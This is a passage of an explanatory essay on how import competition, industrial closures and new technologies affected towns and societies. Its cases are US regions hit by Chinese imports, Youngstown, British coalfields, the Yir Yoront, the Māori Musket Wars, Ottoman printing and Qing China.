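- House prices fell in exposed regions. Renters could live there more cheaply, while owners found it harder to sell at a price that would buy a home elsewhere.
- Benefits such as pensions go further where living is cheap.
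- The places a furniture worker might have moved to were often furniture towns too, and imports had hit them at the same time.

Kirill Borusyak and colleagues proposed the last explanation, and the migration figures give it some support. Fewer people also moved into exposed regions, by almost 0.6 per 100 adults. If would-be newcomers stayed home because the exposed regions had become less attractive, fewer people left their own towns. When many of the places people normally move between suffer together, moves fall in both directions. But the researchers cannot tell where the missing newcomers would have come from, so they cannot show that these people also lived in exposed towns.

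Departures fell only among white workers, whose moves to jobs elsewhere dropped by 1.08 per 100 adults. Departures of Black, Hispanic and other workers rose by 0.79. More college graduates arrived and left, while people without degrees moved less. Lack of money does not explain this pattern well, since white workers were not the poorest. Long-standing ties and home ownership may explain more, because the people who stayed were mostly long-term residents.

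Staying may have been a reasonable choice for the workers, even though it left them competing for jobs in places where their skills were no longer in demand. A fifty-five-year-old former factory worker with a paid-off house and grown children nearby might have gained little by moving to Houston for a warehouse job.

### Exports, cheap goods and the national balance

When Autor and colleagues presented their 2021 paper, Bertrand asked why they counted only imports from China when exports to China had also grown. They answered that the imports were far larger. Between 2000 and 2012, annual American imports of Chinese manufactured goods grew by $292 billion, while annual exports to China grew by $71 billion. Their 2013 paper had found similar effects using imports minus exports, and another group found that exports to China did not affect American manufacturing employment. Exports did more to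 offset the losses in Germany, where they grew along with imports.

Bertrand also pointed to companies that use Chinese parts. A 2018 study by Zhi Wang and colleagues suggested that cheaper parts created more American jobs than direct competition destroyed. But Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that job losses spread from exposed industries to their suppliers, such as the sawmills that sold wood to furniture makers, while industries that bought from exposed sectors gained little. The disagreement matters more for the national job total than for Hickory, because a factory in Ohio that saves money on Chinese screws does not necessarily hire in North Carolina.

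Autor and colleagues still estimate a small gain for the country as a whole, and Hanson said in an interview that nothing in their 2021 paper casts doubt on the idea that free trade raises national output. According to *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, 6.3 per cent of Americans lost real income even after allowing for cheaper goods.

Economists calculate such totals by feeding the regional results into models of the whole economy. Standard models produce income differences between regions only a quarter as large as those Autor and colleagues found. Many of these models assume that workers eventually move to better jobs elsewhere. If few do, the models spread the losses too evenly and understate how much the worst-hit regions lost.

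### Families and health

According to studies that Autor and colleagues review, regions more exposed to Chinese imports also had larger increases in deaths related to drugs and alcohol, especially among young men. Marriage rates fell, and more children grew up with a single parent or in poverty. Earnings fell most among low-paid men, which may have made them less attractive as husbands, and layoffs strained existing families. House values and property tax receipts also fell, leaving local governments with less money for public services when more people needed them.

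These results come from the same comparison between more and less exposed regions, so they show how much worse the exposed places did, but they do not show that imports caused the national rise in drug deaths. Most of the studies also use data that end in the late 2000s. As of 2025, economists still did not know whether the extra deaths and the rise in child poverty had continued, or how children who grew up in these regions would fare as adults.

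## Mill, steel and coal towns that lost their main employer

Economists have followed the American regions exposed to Chinese imports for about two decades. Steel and coal towns lost their main employers earlier, many in the 1970s and 1980s, so figures for these towns now include people too young to have worked in a mill or pit. Many of the towns also depended on a single steelworks or mine, which makes it easier to trace how losing it affected everyone else.

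### How one closure spreads through a town

Suppose a mill pays 4,000 workers $40,000 a year each, or $160 million in all, and they spend half of it with local shops, builders and dentists. When the mill closes, those businesses lose up to $80 million a year in sales. If each local job depends on $80,000 of sales, up to 1,000 more people lose their work, and they cut their own spending too. Benefits and savings reduce these losses at first.

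The local government loses money too, because a big plant often pays much of the local property tax. After the largest closure in Youngstown, Ohio, in 1977, the suburb of Campbell, where most of the mill stood, lost 80 per cent of its tax base, according to a document in Macmillan's *Sources for America's History*. Such a town has to raise its tax rates or spend less on schools, police and roads, and either choice gives people a reason to live elsewhere.

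Young and skilled people find it easiest to leave. *The persistent consequences of adverse shocks* (Rice and Venables, 2020), a study of British districts, argues that migration can therefore harm the place, because the people who leave are the ones a new employer would want. In Britain's former coalfields, pupils do almost as well at school as pupils elsewhere, but only 34 per cent of working-age residents have degree-level qualifications, compared with 44 per cent nationally. *The State of the Coalfields 2024* (Fothergill, Gore and Leather, 2024) attributes this mainly to young people going away to university and then finding work elsewhere.

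Rice and Venables give two reasons why low wages and cheap land often fail to bring new firms to a depressed town. First, in a country with one national labour market, the town's wages cannot fall far below wages elsewhere, and land and buildings are too small a part of most firms' costs to make up the difference. Second, many firms do best near their suppliers, customers and trained workers. Ten engineering firms might all prosper in a former steel town if they moved there together, but none of them would have a reason to move first. The businesses that move easily tend to pay low wages, so a town can regain the number of jobs it lost but at lower pay.

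### Why the houses matter

Places that lose their industry rarely empty quickly. In the 1990s, Las Vegas grew by 61.6 per cent, while Hartford, Connecticut, the fastest-shrinking American city of at least 100,000 people, lost 13.9 per cent of its population. In *Urban Decline and Durable Housing*, Glaeser and Gyourko (2005) attribute this difference to how long houses last. Houses take months to build but stand for decades, so when fewer people want to live in a city, the number of homes barely changes, and prices fall until people are willing to live in those homes.

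Their reasoning starts from the idea that people move until no city offers them a better deal than another:

wages + amenities − housing costs = what the person could get elsewhere

Amenities are the things that make a place pleasant, such as a mild climate. If wages in a town fall by $5,000 a year and nothing else changes, housing there has to become $5,000 a year cheaper for people to stay. Glaeser and Gyourko fitted a simple version of this relationship to 102 American cities in 1980, with all amounts in dollars of 2000:

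median house price = −155,954 + 4.56 × median family income + 1,441 × average January temperature in °F

For a city with a median income of $50,000 and an average January temperature of 25 degrees, the formula gives a house price of about $108,000. If the median income falls to $45,000, the price drops to about $85,000. A modest new house cost about $98,000 to build, not counting the land, so builders would keep working at the higher income and stop at the lower one. Families would go on living in the existing houses, and the city would shrink only as fast as those houses fell down.

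Data on 321 cities between 1970 and 2000 fit this account. Each extra 1 per cent of population loss over a decade went with an extra 1.8 per cent fall in house prices, while each extra 1 per cent of population growth went with a price rise of only 0.23 per cent. Decline was also more persistent. A city that lost an extra 1 per cent of its people in one decade typically lost another 1 per cent in the next, while a city that grew by an extra 1 per cent typically grew by less than an extra half per cent in the next. In Flint, Michigan, and Gary, Indiana, at least two thirds of single-family homes were worth less than they would have cost to build.

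Cheap houses also change who lives in a town. Skilled workers give up more by staying in a weak job market, so they leave. People on pensions or disability benefits lose little from low local wages and gain a lot from low rents. Among shrinking cities, those that lost people faster also had a larger fall in their share of graduates, and this link almost disappeared when the economists accounted for house prices.

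Most of these results are correlations, and low house prices may partly reflect other things that people dislike about a city. To get closer to cause and effect, Glaeser and Gyourko used winter weather, since Americans were increasingly choosing warm cities for reasons unrelated to local housing. This test supported their prediction about population, but the evidence on prices was weaker.

Cheap housing makes up for part of the wages lost by people who stay, but it also leaves the local government with a growing share of residents who need services and can pay little tax.

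### Youngstown, Ohio

Youngstown's economy depended on steel. At its mid-century peak, the city had well over 150,000 people, above-average wages and one of the highest rates of home ownership in the country. On 19 September 1977, known locally as Black Monday, Youngstown Sheet and Tube announced that it was closing its Campbell Works. Accounts of the number of jobs lost immediately range from 4,200 to 5,000.

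The Mahoning Valley, the area around Youngstown, lost 10,000 jobs in the quarter-century after 1950. Then five major mills closed within about four years. The writer Vince Guerrieri puts the valley's losses at 50,000 jobs within five years, though the national recession of the early 1980s must have caused some of these. Gary Steinbeck, a steelworker at the time, recalled in WFMJ's *Youngstown remembers "Black Monday"* that some people found other work, some could barely get by and others never recovered.

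Clergy led the first attempt at revival. Within weeks, a Catholic and an Episcopal bishop had helped found the Ecumenical Coalition of the Mahoning Valley, which planned to buy, modernise and reopen the works. According to the Catholic magazine Commonweal, the coalition won support from churches across the country. It also lobbied for state and federal aid, but the plan collapsed after the federal government refused the loan guarantees it needed.

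General Motors kept making cars at nearby Lordstown until it closed the plant in 2019. Later efforts at revival relied more on research and new industries. America Makes, an institute for 3-D printing, opened in Youngstown in 2012. In August 2026 it hosted Ohio's governor on a tour to celebrate the state's ranking as the best in the country for business, according to The Vindicator's *Economic successes in Ohio, Valley trumpeted* (2026). That month Trumbull County, next to Youngstown, had the highest unemployment rate in Ohio.

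The city itself now has fewer than 65,000 people. The wider area has shrunk much less, so some of the people the city lost probably moved to the suburbs. The table adds together the figures for Mahoning and Trumbull counties in The Vindicator's *Low interest in Valley's high unemployment rate* (2026).

| Mahoning and Trumbull counties | 1990 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People working or looking for work | 229,400 | 188,300 |
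| Unemployed | 17,300 | 8,900 |
| In work (the difference) | 212,100 | 179,400 |
| Unemployment rate | 7.5% | 4.7% |

The number of unemployed people fell by almost half while the number in work fell by 15 per cent. Both could fall because people retired, moved away or stopped looking for work. The comparison starts thirteen years after Black Monday, so it misses the worst of the losses.

More recent figures are slightly better. The metropolitan area's labour force grew by nearly 4,000, or about 2 per cent, between 2021 and 2025, although 2021 was a pandemic year. Trumbull's unemployment rate fell to 4.3 per cent in October 2026, joint second in the state, according to The Vindicator's *Valley counties remain in Top 10 of state's unemployment ratings* (2026).

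### The British coalfields and hidden unemployment

Britain's coal industry employed 1.1 million miners in 1913 and still had 237,000 workers in 1980. In 1984 the miners began a year-long strike to prevent pit closures, and lost. Almost the whole industry then closed. Its last large deep mine, Kellingley in Yorkshire, shut in December 2015.

Recorded unemployment rose much less than one might expect. In the 1990s Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill of Sheffield Hallam University began to document what had happened to the men. Most of the adjustment came from men leaving the labour market, mainly for incapacity benefits, which the state pays to people too ill or disabled to work. Mining had damaged the health of many of these men, and employers with plenty of applicants had little reason to choose someone with a bad back. As people competed for the remaining jobs, the least healthy tended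 to lose out whether or not they had been miners, so claims spread to other men and later to women.

These men were not counted as unemployed because the official rate includes only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks and could start within two. Suppose a pit village has 1,000 men of working age: 900 work, 50 are looking for work and 50 are doing neither. The unemployment rate is 50 out of 950, or 5.3 per cent. Then the pit closes and 200 men move to incapacity benefits, so 700 work, 50 are looking and 250 are doing neither. The unemployment rate rises only to 6.7 per cent, while the share of men in work falls from 90 to 70 per cent.

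To estimate this hidden unemployment, the Sheffield Hallam researchers compare the share of people on incapacity benefits in each area with the share in the parts of Britain closest to full employment, after allowing for differences in underlying health. They count the excess as people who would be working if there were enough jobs. They put unemployment in the former coalfields in 2022 at 7.3 per cent of all adults aged 16 to 64. The official rate in 2023 was 3.7 per cent of people working or looking for work, or about 3 per cent of all working-age adults. More than half of coalfield unemployment was therefore hidden.

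The allowance for health is the weakest part of the method. Losing a job can damage health, as the Pennsylvania death records suggest, so some of the excess claimants may now be too ill to work. Fothergill and colleagues accept that most of the hidden unemployed are not looking for work. In 2023 just over 400,000 people in the coalfields, one in nine working-age adults, claimed incapacity benefits. Mining injuries cannot explain most of these claims, because nearly all the former miners have reached pension age.

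By number alone, the jobs have come back. The coalfields, with 5.7 million residents, gained 220,000 jobs between 2012 and 2022, more than the coal industry had lost since the strike. (Perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 of these came from a change in tax rules that moved self-employed people into the count of employees.) Yet the coalfields still have far fewer jobs for their size than the rest of the country:

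| | Former coalfields | Great Britain | Main regional cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs per 100 working-age residents, 2022 | 57 | 75 | 88 |
| Working-age adults in work, excluding students, 2023 | 77.4% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| Working-age adults on out-of-work benefits, 2023 | 16.6% | 13.3% | 17.2% |
| Unemployment including hidden, 2022 | 7.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| Residents aged 16 to 34, 2021 | 22.2% | 24.2% | 31.8% |

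The big cities have slightly higher rates of benefit claims and hidden unemployment than the coalfields, though they have plenty of jobs, many of which go to commuters. About 350,000 more people commute out of the coalfields than into them.

Warehouses supplied nearly 30 per cent of the new coalfield jobs, and often stand on old colliery sites. They now employ about 176,000 people, many in Yorkshire, which is central and close to the motorways. Fothergill and colleagues think many local people, especially those who are older or less fit, avoid this work, and that employers have hired young migrants instead. In the English and Welsh coalfields, the number of working-age residents born abroad grew by 104,000 between 2011 and 2021, equal to more than half the growth in jobs. Many of the new jobs went to newcomers, as they did in the American regions exposed to Chinese imports.

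Some coalfield communities are much poorer than the coalfield average. The pit in Maerdy, at the top of a valley in South Wales, closed in 1990. In 2021 only 53 per cent of working-age adults there had jobs, and in 2023 38 per cent were on out-of-work benefits. In Aylesham, a pit village in Kent, 76 per cent had jobs, above the average for England and Wales. Fothergill and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the surrounding area. Kent had only four pits, so people in Aylesham could look for work in neighbouring towns, while in South Wales the neighbouring towns were losing their pits too.

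### How long the gap lasts

Pit closures were part of a wider loss of industrial work in Britain. Manufacturing employment fell from 7.7 million to 6.3 million in the 1970s alone. Rice and Venables used censuses to follow 344 local districts in England and Wales from 1971 to 2011. For each census, they subtracted the average share of men in work across all districts from each district's share, which removes national ups and downs.

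In 1971, employment rates in the worst-hit districts were on average in the middle of the range. By 1981 they were more than 6 percentage points below average, and thirty years later they were still 5 points below. For every 10 points a district lost in the 1970s, it was typically 11 points down by 1991 and 8.8 points down by 2011. Fewer than one in ten of the worst-hit districts had above-average male employment by 2011.

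Women's employment fell too, but later. In a district where men's employment had dropped by 10 points, women's was down by 4.4 points in 1981 and about 9 points in 1991. That delay is consistent with losses spreading from mills and shipyards to shops and offices. The 1970s shock also predicted employment in 2011 almost as well for men aged 25 to 34 as for older men, even though most of the younger group were born after it began.

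Pay also remained lower, especially for the better paid. For men, a 10-point loss in the 1970s was associated with hourly pay in 2015 that was 11 per cent lower a quarter of the way up the local pay scale and 20 per cent lower three quarters of the way up. These gaps shrink but remain after allowing for general differences between regions. Of the 65 English districts with the largest shocks, 38 were among the most deprived fifth of districts in 2015, though more than half of those 38 had above-average male employment in 1971.

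These comparisons are descriptive and cannot separate the effect of the shock from that of other differences between places. They may also slightly overstate how persistent the losses were. If a district's employment rate happened to be unusually high in 1971, a return to normal would be measured as both a large shock and a lasting loss. This could not produce such a strong pattern across so many districts.

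Such gaps have narrowed before. The Depression of the 1930s hit some British regions much harder than others, but the differences shrank a great deal in the 1950s and 1960s, when the national economy was growing strongly.

### What closed the mills and the pits

Labour-saving technology was one of several causes, and how much it contributed depends on the industry and the period. In American steel the main new technology was the minimill, which melts scrap in an electric furnace instead of making iron from ore and coke. Using plant records from 1963 to 2002, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2015) found in *Reallocation and Technology* that the replacement of older mills by minimills accounts for a third of the industry's productivity growth. NBER's summary of an early draft, *Reallocation and Technology* (2013), put that share at about half. Competition from minimills also pushed the surviving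 older mills to become more productive.

These are shares of productivity growth, not of job losses. Job losses also depend on how much more steel people buy when it gets cheaper. If demand responded as weakly as Bessen estimates it did by 1982, halving the labour needed per ton would leave the industry with 56 per cent of its jobs.

Minimills cannot have been the main reason for Black Monday, because they then mostly made simple products such as bars and did not start making sheet steel until the late 1980s. Youngstown's mills were old and competed with newer mills in Japan and Europe in a market that had weakened after the 1973 oil crisis. William Alcorn stresses in *Youngstown still reeling from effects of Black Monday* that steel was in trouble across the country.

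The Lykes Corporation, a New Orleans conglomerate, took over Sheet and Tube in 1969. According to the document in the Macmillan collection, Lykes was to blame for the closure because it invested only about a quarter of what the plant needed to avoid deteriorating and spent the mill's cash on other projects. This neglect probably brought the closure forward. But it may partly have been a response to competition, since a company that expects an old mill to lose to newer ones has little reason to spend money on it.

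Lost sales eliminated more jobs in British steel than labour-saving machines did. Output fell from 28 million tons in 1970 to 13 million in 1980, so the industry would have needed far fewer workers even if its methods had not changed. British shipyards launched 1.3 million tons of merchant ships in 1970 and 0.2 million in 1981.

Lower sales and labour-saving methods contributed roughly equally to the loss of nearly four in five British coal jobs between 1913 and 1980. In 1913 miners dug 292 million tons, about 265 tons each. In 1980 the industry produced about 130 million tons, or roughly 550 per worker, so output had fallen by more than half while output per worker had doubled. Technology also caused some of the lost sales, because oil and gas replaced coal in ships, trains and homes. After 1980 policy mattered more. The government stopped supporting loss-making pits, and power stations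 turned to imported coal and then to gas.

### What regeneration money achieved

Jick and Usher (2026), in *Why AI Could Create More Places Like Youngstown, Ohio*, call Youngstown a symbol of what can happen when America "stands idly by". In Britain, the government and the European Union paid for regional aid throughout the decades that Rice and Venables studied, but the two economists conclude that it was not enough to offset the damage. Governments send aid to places that are doing badly, and Rice and Venables did not estimate how those places would have done without it. Their evidence shows that the aid failed to close the gap, but the gap might have been wider without it.

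Public bodies cleared the colliery sites and grassed over the waste heaps, and some of that land now holds warehouses. But cleared land brought employers mainly where the location already suited them. Between 2012 and 2022, warehousing and wholesale jobs rose by 26,000 in the Yorkshire coalfield but fell by 500 in South Wales. Aylesham's colliery site is still derelict because the landowner would not cooperate, yet the village recovered. It benefited from well-regarded community projects and new business units.

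Corby, an English steel town, recovered almost completely. It received quick and generous help, but it was also close to the main routes between London and the North, and Rice and Venables suspect that both mattered.

The Coalfields Regeneration Trust (2024), a charity that funds local projects and builds small industrial units, counted more than 68,000 people who benefited directly from its work in 2023/24. This count does not show how many of them would have found work or training anyway. The trust also commissioned the 2024 coalfields report and has an interest in showing that the need continues, but the report's figures come largely from official statistics.

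Programmes designed around local needs probably create jobs more cheaply than cash grants and tax breaks, as Tim Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute in Michigan, argues in Econofact's *Can Distressed Places be Revived?* (2026). A tax break often pays a firm for jobs it would have created anyway, whereas training or a new access road can remove the obstacle that kept employers away.

Bartik also rejects the objection that such programmes only move jobs around. A job that moves from a city where almost everyone has work to a town where many people do not is more likely to employ someone who would otherwise be out of work. Etherington, Gray and Buckner, who studied the effects of austerity on the British coalfields, would rather put the money into public services and secure jobs, with unions and residents involved in the decisions.

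Bartik's argument depends on local people getting the jobs, and coalfield warehouses show how that can fail. Building new houses would not help much either where existing ones sell for less than they cost to build. In 2023 the coalfields needed another 90,000 residents in work to match the national employment rate, 10,000 more than in 2018.

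## Whole societies unsettled or overtaken by a new technology

Youngstown lost its mills and more than half of its people, but it still had courts, schools and a federal government that paid pensions. In some other places, a new technology has disturbed the social order. A tool or weapon can spread faster than people can adapt their rules about who may own, lend and use it. Rulers can also keep a technology out because it threatens their position, and the society then falls behind its rivals.

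It is harder to show that a technology damaged a whole society than that it eliminated jobs. Nobody kept payroll records, and historians can seldom find a similar society that the technology did not reach for comparison. The technology also tended to arrive with missionaries, diseases or foreign armies, any of which could have caused the damage.

### Steel axes among the Yir Yoront

The Yir Yoront lived by hunting, fishing and gathering on the west coast of Cape York Peninsula, in northern Australia. *Steel axes for stone-age Australians* (Sharp, 1952) describes what happened when Anglican missionaries gave them steel hatchets. Lauriston Sharp, an American anthropologist, had spent 29 months among the Yir Yoront and their neighbours between 1933 and 1935.

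Only men had made and owned the old stone axes. The stone came from quarries some 400 miles to the south, and a chain of trading partners passed the axe heads north in exchange for spears tipped with stingray barbs. Women used axes more than men did, mostly to cut firewood. But a woman had to borrow one from her husband or another male relative, which reinforced his authority over her.

The missionaries gave steel axes to people they thought deserving, including women and young men. Older men, who tended to distrust the mission, sometimes had to borrow an axe from a woman or a youth. A man who could get an axe from the mission also needed trading partners less, and had less reason to attend the large yearly gatherings where partners met. According to Sharp, people mostly slept in the time that steel axes saved.

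Sharp expected the worst damage to be to the Yir Yoront's beliefs. Each clan owned a set of totems, the things and places that myths linked to its ancestors. The stone axe belonged to one clan, but the steel axe came from white people, whom the Yir Yoront associated with ghosts, a totem of another clan. Nobody could settle which clan the steel axe belonged to. Sharp wrote that the steel axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". He predicted that the Yir Yoront would abandon their totemic beliefs altogether, and that anxiety and apathy would follow.

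In *Goods and Gods*, the anthropologist John Taylor checked Sharp's account. In 1968 he began fieldwork at Edward River, a mission founded in 1938, where some Yir Yoront lived with several of the neighbouring groups that Sharp had studied. Few people still went to church, although the mission's records of some 270 baptisms in a settlement of about 280 people suggested that Christianity had replaced the old beliefs. Children and adults could recite their totems without hesitation, and men still owned the axes while women borrowed them.

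People had fitted the newcomers into their myths. In one new story, God gave the Old People guns, books and pencils, but they found the letters too hard, handed everything back and kept their spears. An older story about a burning hut had probably acquired a new ending, in which the people who jumped out first, unburnt, were white. Families had once abandoned a hut after a death in it, but they could not do this with the modern houses that the state provided. The settlement developed a new ceremony to "open" a dead person's house with mourning, a feast and dancing, some of it modelled on Torres Strait Islander customs.

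Taylor thinks Sharp misunderstood what totems were for. Sharp had recorded more than 220 totems for one clan of about 40 people, and concluded that the system had to account for everything in the world. In Taylor's view, totems mainly marked events in the myths that justified a clan's claim to its land, so an object without a story caused no crisis. When Taylor asked about the story place for feral pigs, a man told him there must be one somewhere, and that it probably belonged to a white man.

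Taylor's evidence is strong against the prediction that belief would collapse. It is weaker against Sharp's description of the 1930s, because a disruption could have been real and then passed. Taylor accepts that people were anxious at the time, but attributes this to uncertainty about how to get a regular supply of European goods, which they resolved by inviting the Anglicans to set up a mission. Some customs did end. Edward River held its last initiation ceremony in 1946, and the rites meant to increase food species stopped once people could buy food at the settlement store. But the mission brought a settled village, Christian teaching and a ban on the old funeral practices as well as axes, so nobody can tell how much the axe alone would have changed.

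### The Musket Wars

In New Zealand, Māori tribes bought muskets from European traders, and some tribes got far more than others. The first guns were slow to load and unreliable. Around 1807 the northern tribe Ngāpuhi took some into battle and lost to Ngāti Whātua, who had only traditional weapons.

Tribes gained an advantage by having many muskets. In 1820 one musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, according to *Musket costs*, a page of Te Ara, New Zealand's national encyclopedia. The next year the Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika came home from overseas with about 300 muskets, which would have cost about 60,000 baskets at that price. According to Keane's *Musket wars*, Ngāpuhi defeated at least five other tribes over the following six years.

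An early lead in guns helped tribes get more of them. Victors often put their captives to work growing more crops, which they traded for guns, according to *The Musket Wars* on NZHistory, a government history website. Tribes without guns faced death, slavery or exile, so they had to arm as well. Some that lost their land attacked others farther away. Waikato tribes drove out the chief Te Rauparaha and his people, Ngāti Toa, in 1821. Ngāti Toa moved south, took Kāpiti Island and from 1827 conquered much of the northern South Island.

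Te Ara's *The musket-wars period* gives a likely total of around 20,000 deaths from direct and indirect causes, but adds that the real number is unknown. NZHistory puts the population at perhaps 100,000. If both figures are right, the wars killed the equivalent of a fifth of the population in about two decades, or roughly 1 per cent a year. Both figures are rough, and indirect deaths are especially hard to count.

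Historians also disagree about how much the musket contributed to the wars. Angela Ballara argues that these wars followed Māori custom and often avenged old grievances, so they would have happened without muskets, though with fewer deaths. She and James Belich think the potato, another European import, contributed more to the killing than the gun did. Only men could grow kūmara, the traditional sweet potato, because its cultivation involved ritual. Women and slaves could grow potatoes, which also yielded more food per hectare. Men therefore had more time to fight, and war parties had enough food to travel much farther.

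Their argument explains why war parties could go so far and stay away so long, but not why the balance shifted so sharply towards Ngāpuhi in the 1820s, since other tribes could grow potatoes too. Muskets probably decided who won in those years, while potatoes and old grievances kept the wars going.

The easy victories ended when every tribe had guns. Māori redesigned their forts, called pā, with a light outer fence to slow attackers and a trench behind the inner fence from which defenders could fire. Campaigns became too expensive, European diseases were killing many people, and by the 1830s tribes were increasingly competing through trade instead. Tribes with enough muskets could also stop growing so much food to pay for them.

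According to Te Ara, disease reduced the Māori population far more in the decades after the wars than the wars had, so the long decline is not evidence of what muskets did. Colonial rule made some effects of the wars permanent. The colony's Native Land Court later fixed tribal boundaries as they had stood in 1840, when Britain and Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, so a tribe that had lost its land in the 1820s could not count on the old boundaries in court.

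### Why rulers might keep a technology out

Workers broke machines to defend their livelihoods, but it is less obvious why a ruler would block new technology, because a richer country normally pays more tax. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains such resistance by a "political replacement effect". New technology can enrich rival groups or make unrest harder to control, which raises the chance that the ruler will lose power.

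Suppose a ruler collects 10 million a year and expects to stay in power for twenty years, for a total of 200 million. Railways would raise the yearly income to 13 million but cut the expected reign to twelve years, for a total of 156 million, so the ruler does better without them. In principle the country could allow railways and promise to compensate the ruler, but once the ruler has fallen, nobody has any reason to keep that promise.

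In this theory, rulers facing strong competition welcome innovation because they need growth to survive, and thoroughly secure rulers welcome it because they have nothing to fear from it. Rulers in between, who have a great deal of power that change could take away, block it. Acemoglu and Robinson put the United States in the first group, nineteenth-century Britain and Germany in the second, and Russia and Austria-Hungary in the third. Russia's rulers at first opposed even railways. After industry grew there, social unrest followed, and then the revolution of 1905.

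The theory predicts that foreign threats weaken a ruler's motive to block industry, because a backward country risks invasion. Russia began to industrialise in earnest after it lost the Crimean War, and Japan after the United States put it under military pressure. A weakness of the theory is that nobody can measure a ruler's security directly, so historians who already know which governments blocked industry may be tempted to classify those as the insecure ones.

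### Printing in Arabic script in the Ottoman Empire

Printers were working in more than 110 places in Europe by 1480, about thirty years after Gutenberg began printing in Mainz. The Ottoman government did not authorise a press for Turkish, then written in Arabic script, until the 1720s. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) argues that the sultans restricted printing because it would have made taxes harder to collect.

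A ruler people see as legitimate can collect more tax with less force. Ottoman sultans got much of their legitimacy from religious scholars, whose Friday sermons named the sultan as sovereign. In the sixteenth century the empire's chief jurist ruled that a tithe, nominally a tenth of the harvest, could lawfully be as high as half. Scholars owed their influence partly to teaching in person and aloud, and cheap books would have let people learn without them.

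The economists express the sultan's choice as

tax revenue = b × S × θ × e^(γθ)

where S is output without the new technology and b sets the basic tax share. θ is the factor by which output grows, and equals 1 if nobody uses the technology. γ is positive if the technology strengthens the ruler's legitimacy and negative if it weakens it. The table works through an invented case in which unrestricted printing would double output.

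| Effect on legitimacy (γ) | Revenue with unrestricted printing | The ruler's best policy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 56% higher | Allow it freely |
| −0.8 | 10% lower | Allow only enough to raise output by a quarter, which raises revenue by 2% |
| −1.2 | 40% lower | Ban it |

The model also explains why the Ottomans welcomed guns. Firearms won territory and made soldiers more effective tax collectors, so they raised both output and the ruler's share. By the mid-sixteenth century most janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, carried them. So a general hostility to foreign inventions cannot explain the delay in printing. In western Europe, kings had come to depend less on the Church for legitimacy, and universities had ended the Church's control of book production before Gutenberg. According to Coşgel and colleagues, Ottoman religious scholars had also lost standing by the eighteenth century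 and the sultans relied more on local notables, so printing had become less dangerous to the sultans.

The evidence for a ban is the weakest point in this account. Many histories mention an edict of the 1480s that threatened printers with death, but nobody has found it, as Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge. The historian Kathryn Schwartz traced the story in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017). According to a summary by the book historian Ann Blair (2023), it goes back to André Thevet, an unreliable French travel writer who told it in 1584 without giving a source. Schwartz found only two decrees by sultans about printed books. One, from 1588, protected Italian merchants who imported books in Arabic script, and the other authorised the new press in 1727.

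Thevet dated the ban on printing to 1483. But that year Sultan Bayezid II received a printed geography book as a gift from Florence, according to Leber's *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*, and ten years later Jewish refugees from Spain opened a press in Istanbul. Coşgel and colleagues reply that the restriction covered only Arabic script, and that the permission of the 1720s reads as if it lifted a restriction, since it promised that printing would "not again be hidden". But their case rests largely on the wording of a document that the printer İbrahim Müteferrika used to promote his business.

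Leber's explanation is that too few people wanted to buy printed books. Literacy may have been as low as 2 or 3 per cent even around 1800, and imports could meet the small demand. Müteferrika and his successors printed only 33 books between 1727 and the end of the century, which seems to support this. But the chief jurist's ruling had excluded works on Islamic law, theology and the Quran, and most readers who bought from the empire's Jewish and Christian presses bought religious books. So the ruling, as well as low demand, may explain the low output. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, notes that scholars still debate whether Müteferrika ever wanted to print religious works.

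*Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023), however, shows that religious scholars checked the press's texts from the start and that senior judges helped to revive it after Müteferrika died. This does not refute Coşgel and colleagues, whose argument concerns the centuries before 1727, but it makes it unlikely that religious scholars were always hostile to printing. Historians have also identified tax receipts block-printed in Arabic script in the 1690s, which *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) attributes either to the government or to forgers. If the government ordered them, it was already willing to use printing for its own purposes.

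Low demand and a restriction on religious books probably explain the delay better than a ban. It is also unclear how much the delay harmed the empire. Wages in Istanbul were already well below those in north-western Europe by the early sixteenth century, when printing was only about fifty years old and could hardly have caused the gap. The empire also made some of its greatest conquests, including Egypt in 1517, without a Turkish press.

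### Qing China's arsenals and railways

The Manchu Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1912, faced foreign threats as severe as those against Japan. Britain defeated it in 1842, and British and French troops occupied Beijing in 1860. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts that such threats weaken resistance to new technology, and to some extent they did. From the 1860s provincial officials built modern arsenals and shipyards, including the Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai and a navy yard at Fuzhou. The northern fleet bought two large battleships from Germany. Japan nevertheless destroyed or captured most of that fleet in the war of 1894–95.

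Some of the resistance fits the theory. Officials earned their posts by passing examinations in the Confucian classics, so Western subjects threatened the value of what they knew. In 1867 the senior scholar Woren led a campaign against teaching Western mathematics and astronomy to men who had passed those examinations. The court kept the examinations until 1905. The dynasty also had reason to fear strong armies under Chinese commanders. Soldiers from its own modernised army started the 1911 revolution that ended Qing rule.

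The best-known case of officials blocking a new technology is less clear. In 1876 a British company opened a short railway near Shanghai without official permission, and the next year the authorities bought it and tore it up. Shen Baozhen, the governor-general responsible, did not want foreigners to control a railway on Chinese soil. He had previously run the Fuzhou navy yard, so he was hardly opposed to Western machines.

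Weak state finances probably harmed military reform more than blocking did. The Kangxi emperor had promised in 1712 never to raise the poll-tax quota, and his successors left the land tax almost unchanged, although the population more than doubled by 1850. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, a civil war that killed perhaps 20 million people, then forced the court to let provinces raise their own taxes and armies. Treaties with the Western powers also limited import duties to about 5 per cent. As a result, the arsenals and fleets depended on particular governors, and in 1894 the northern fleet fought Japan with little help from the other fleets. Japan's new government, by contrast, had reformed its land tax in the 1870s and controlled its armed forces centrally.

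Defeat made the shortage worse. China had to pay Japan 200 million taels of silver, more than twice the central government's annual revenue, which left less money for railways, schools and factories.

### Whether "collapse" is the right word

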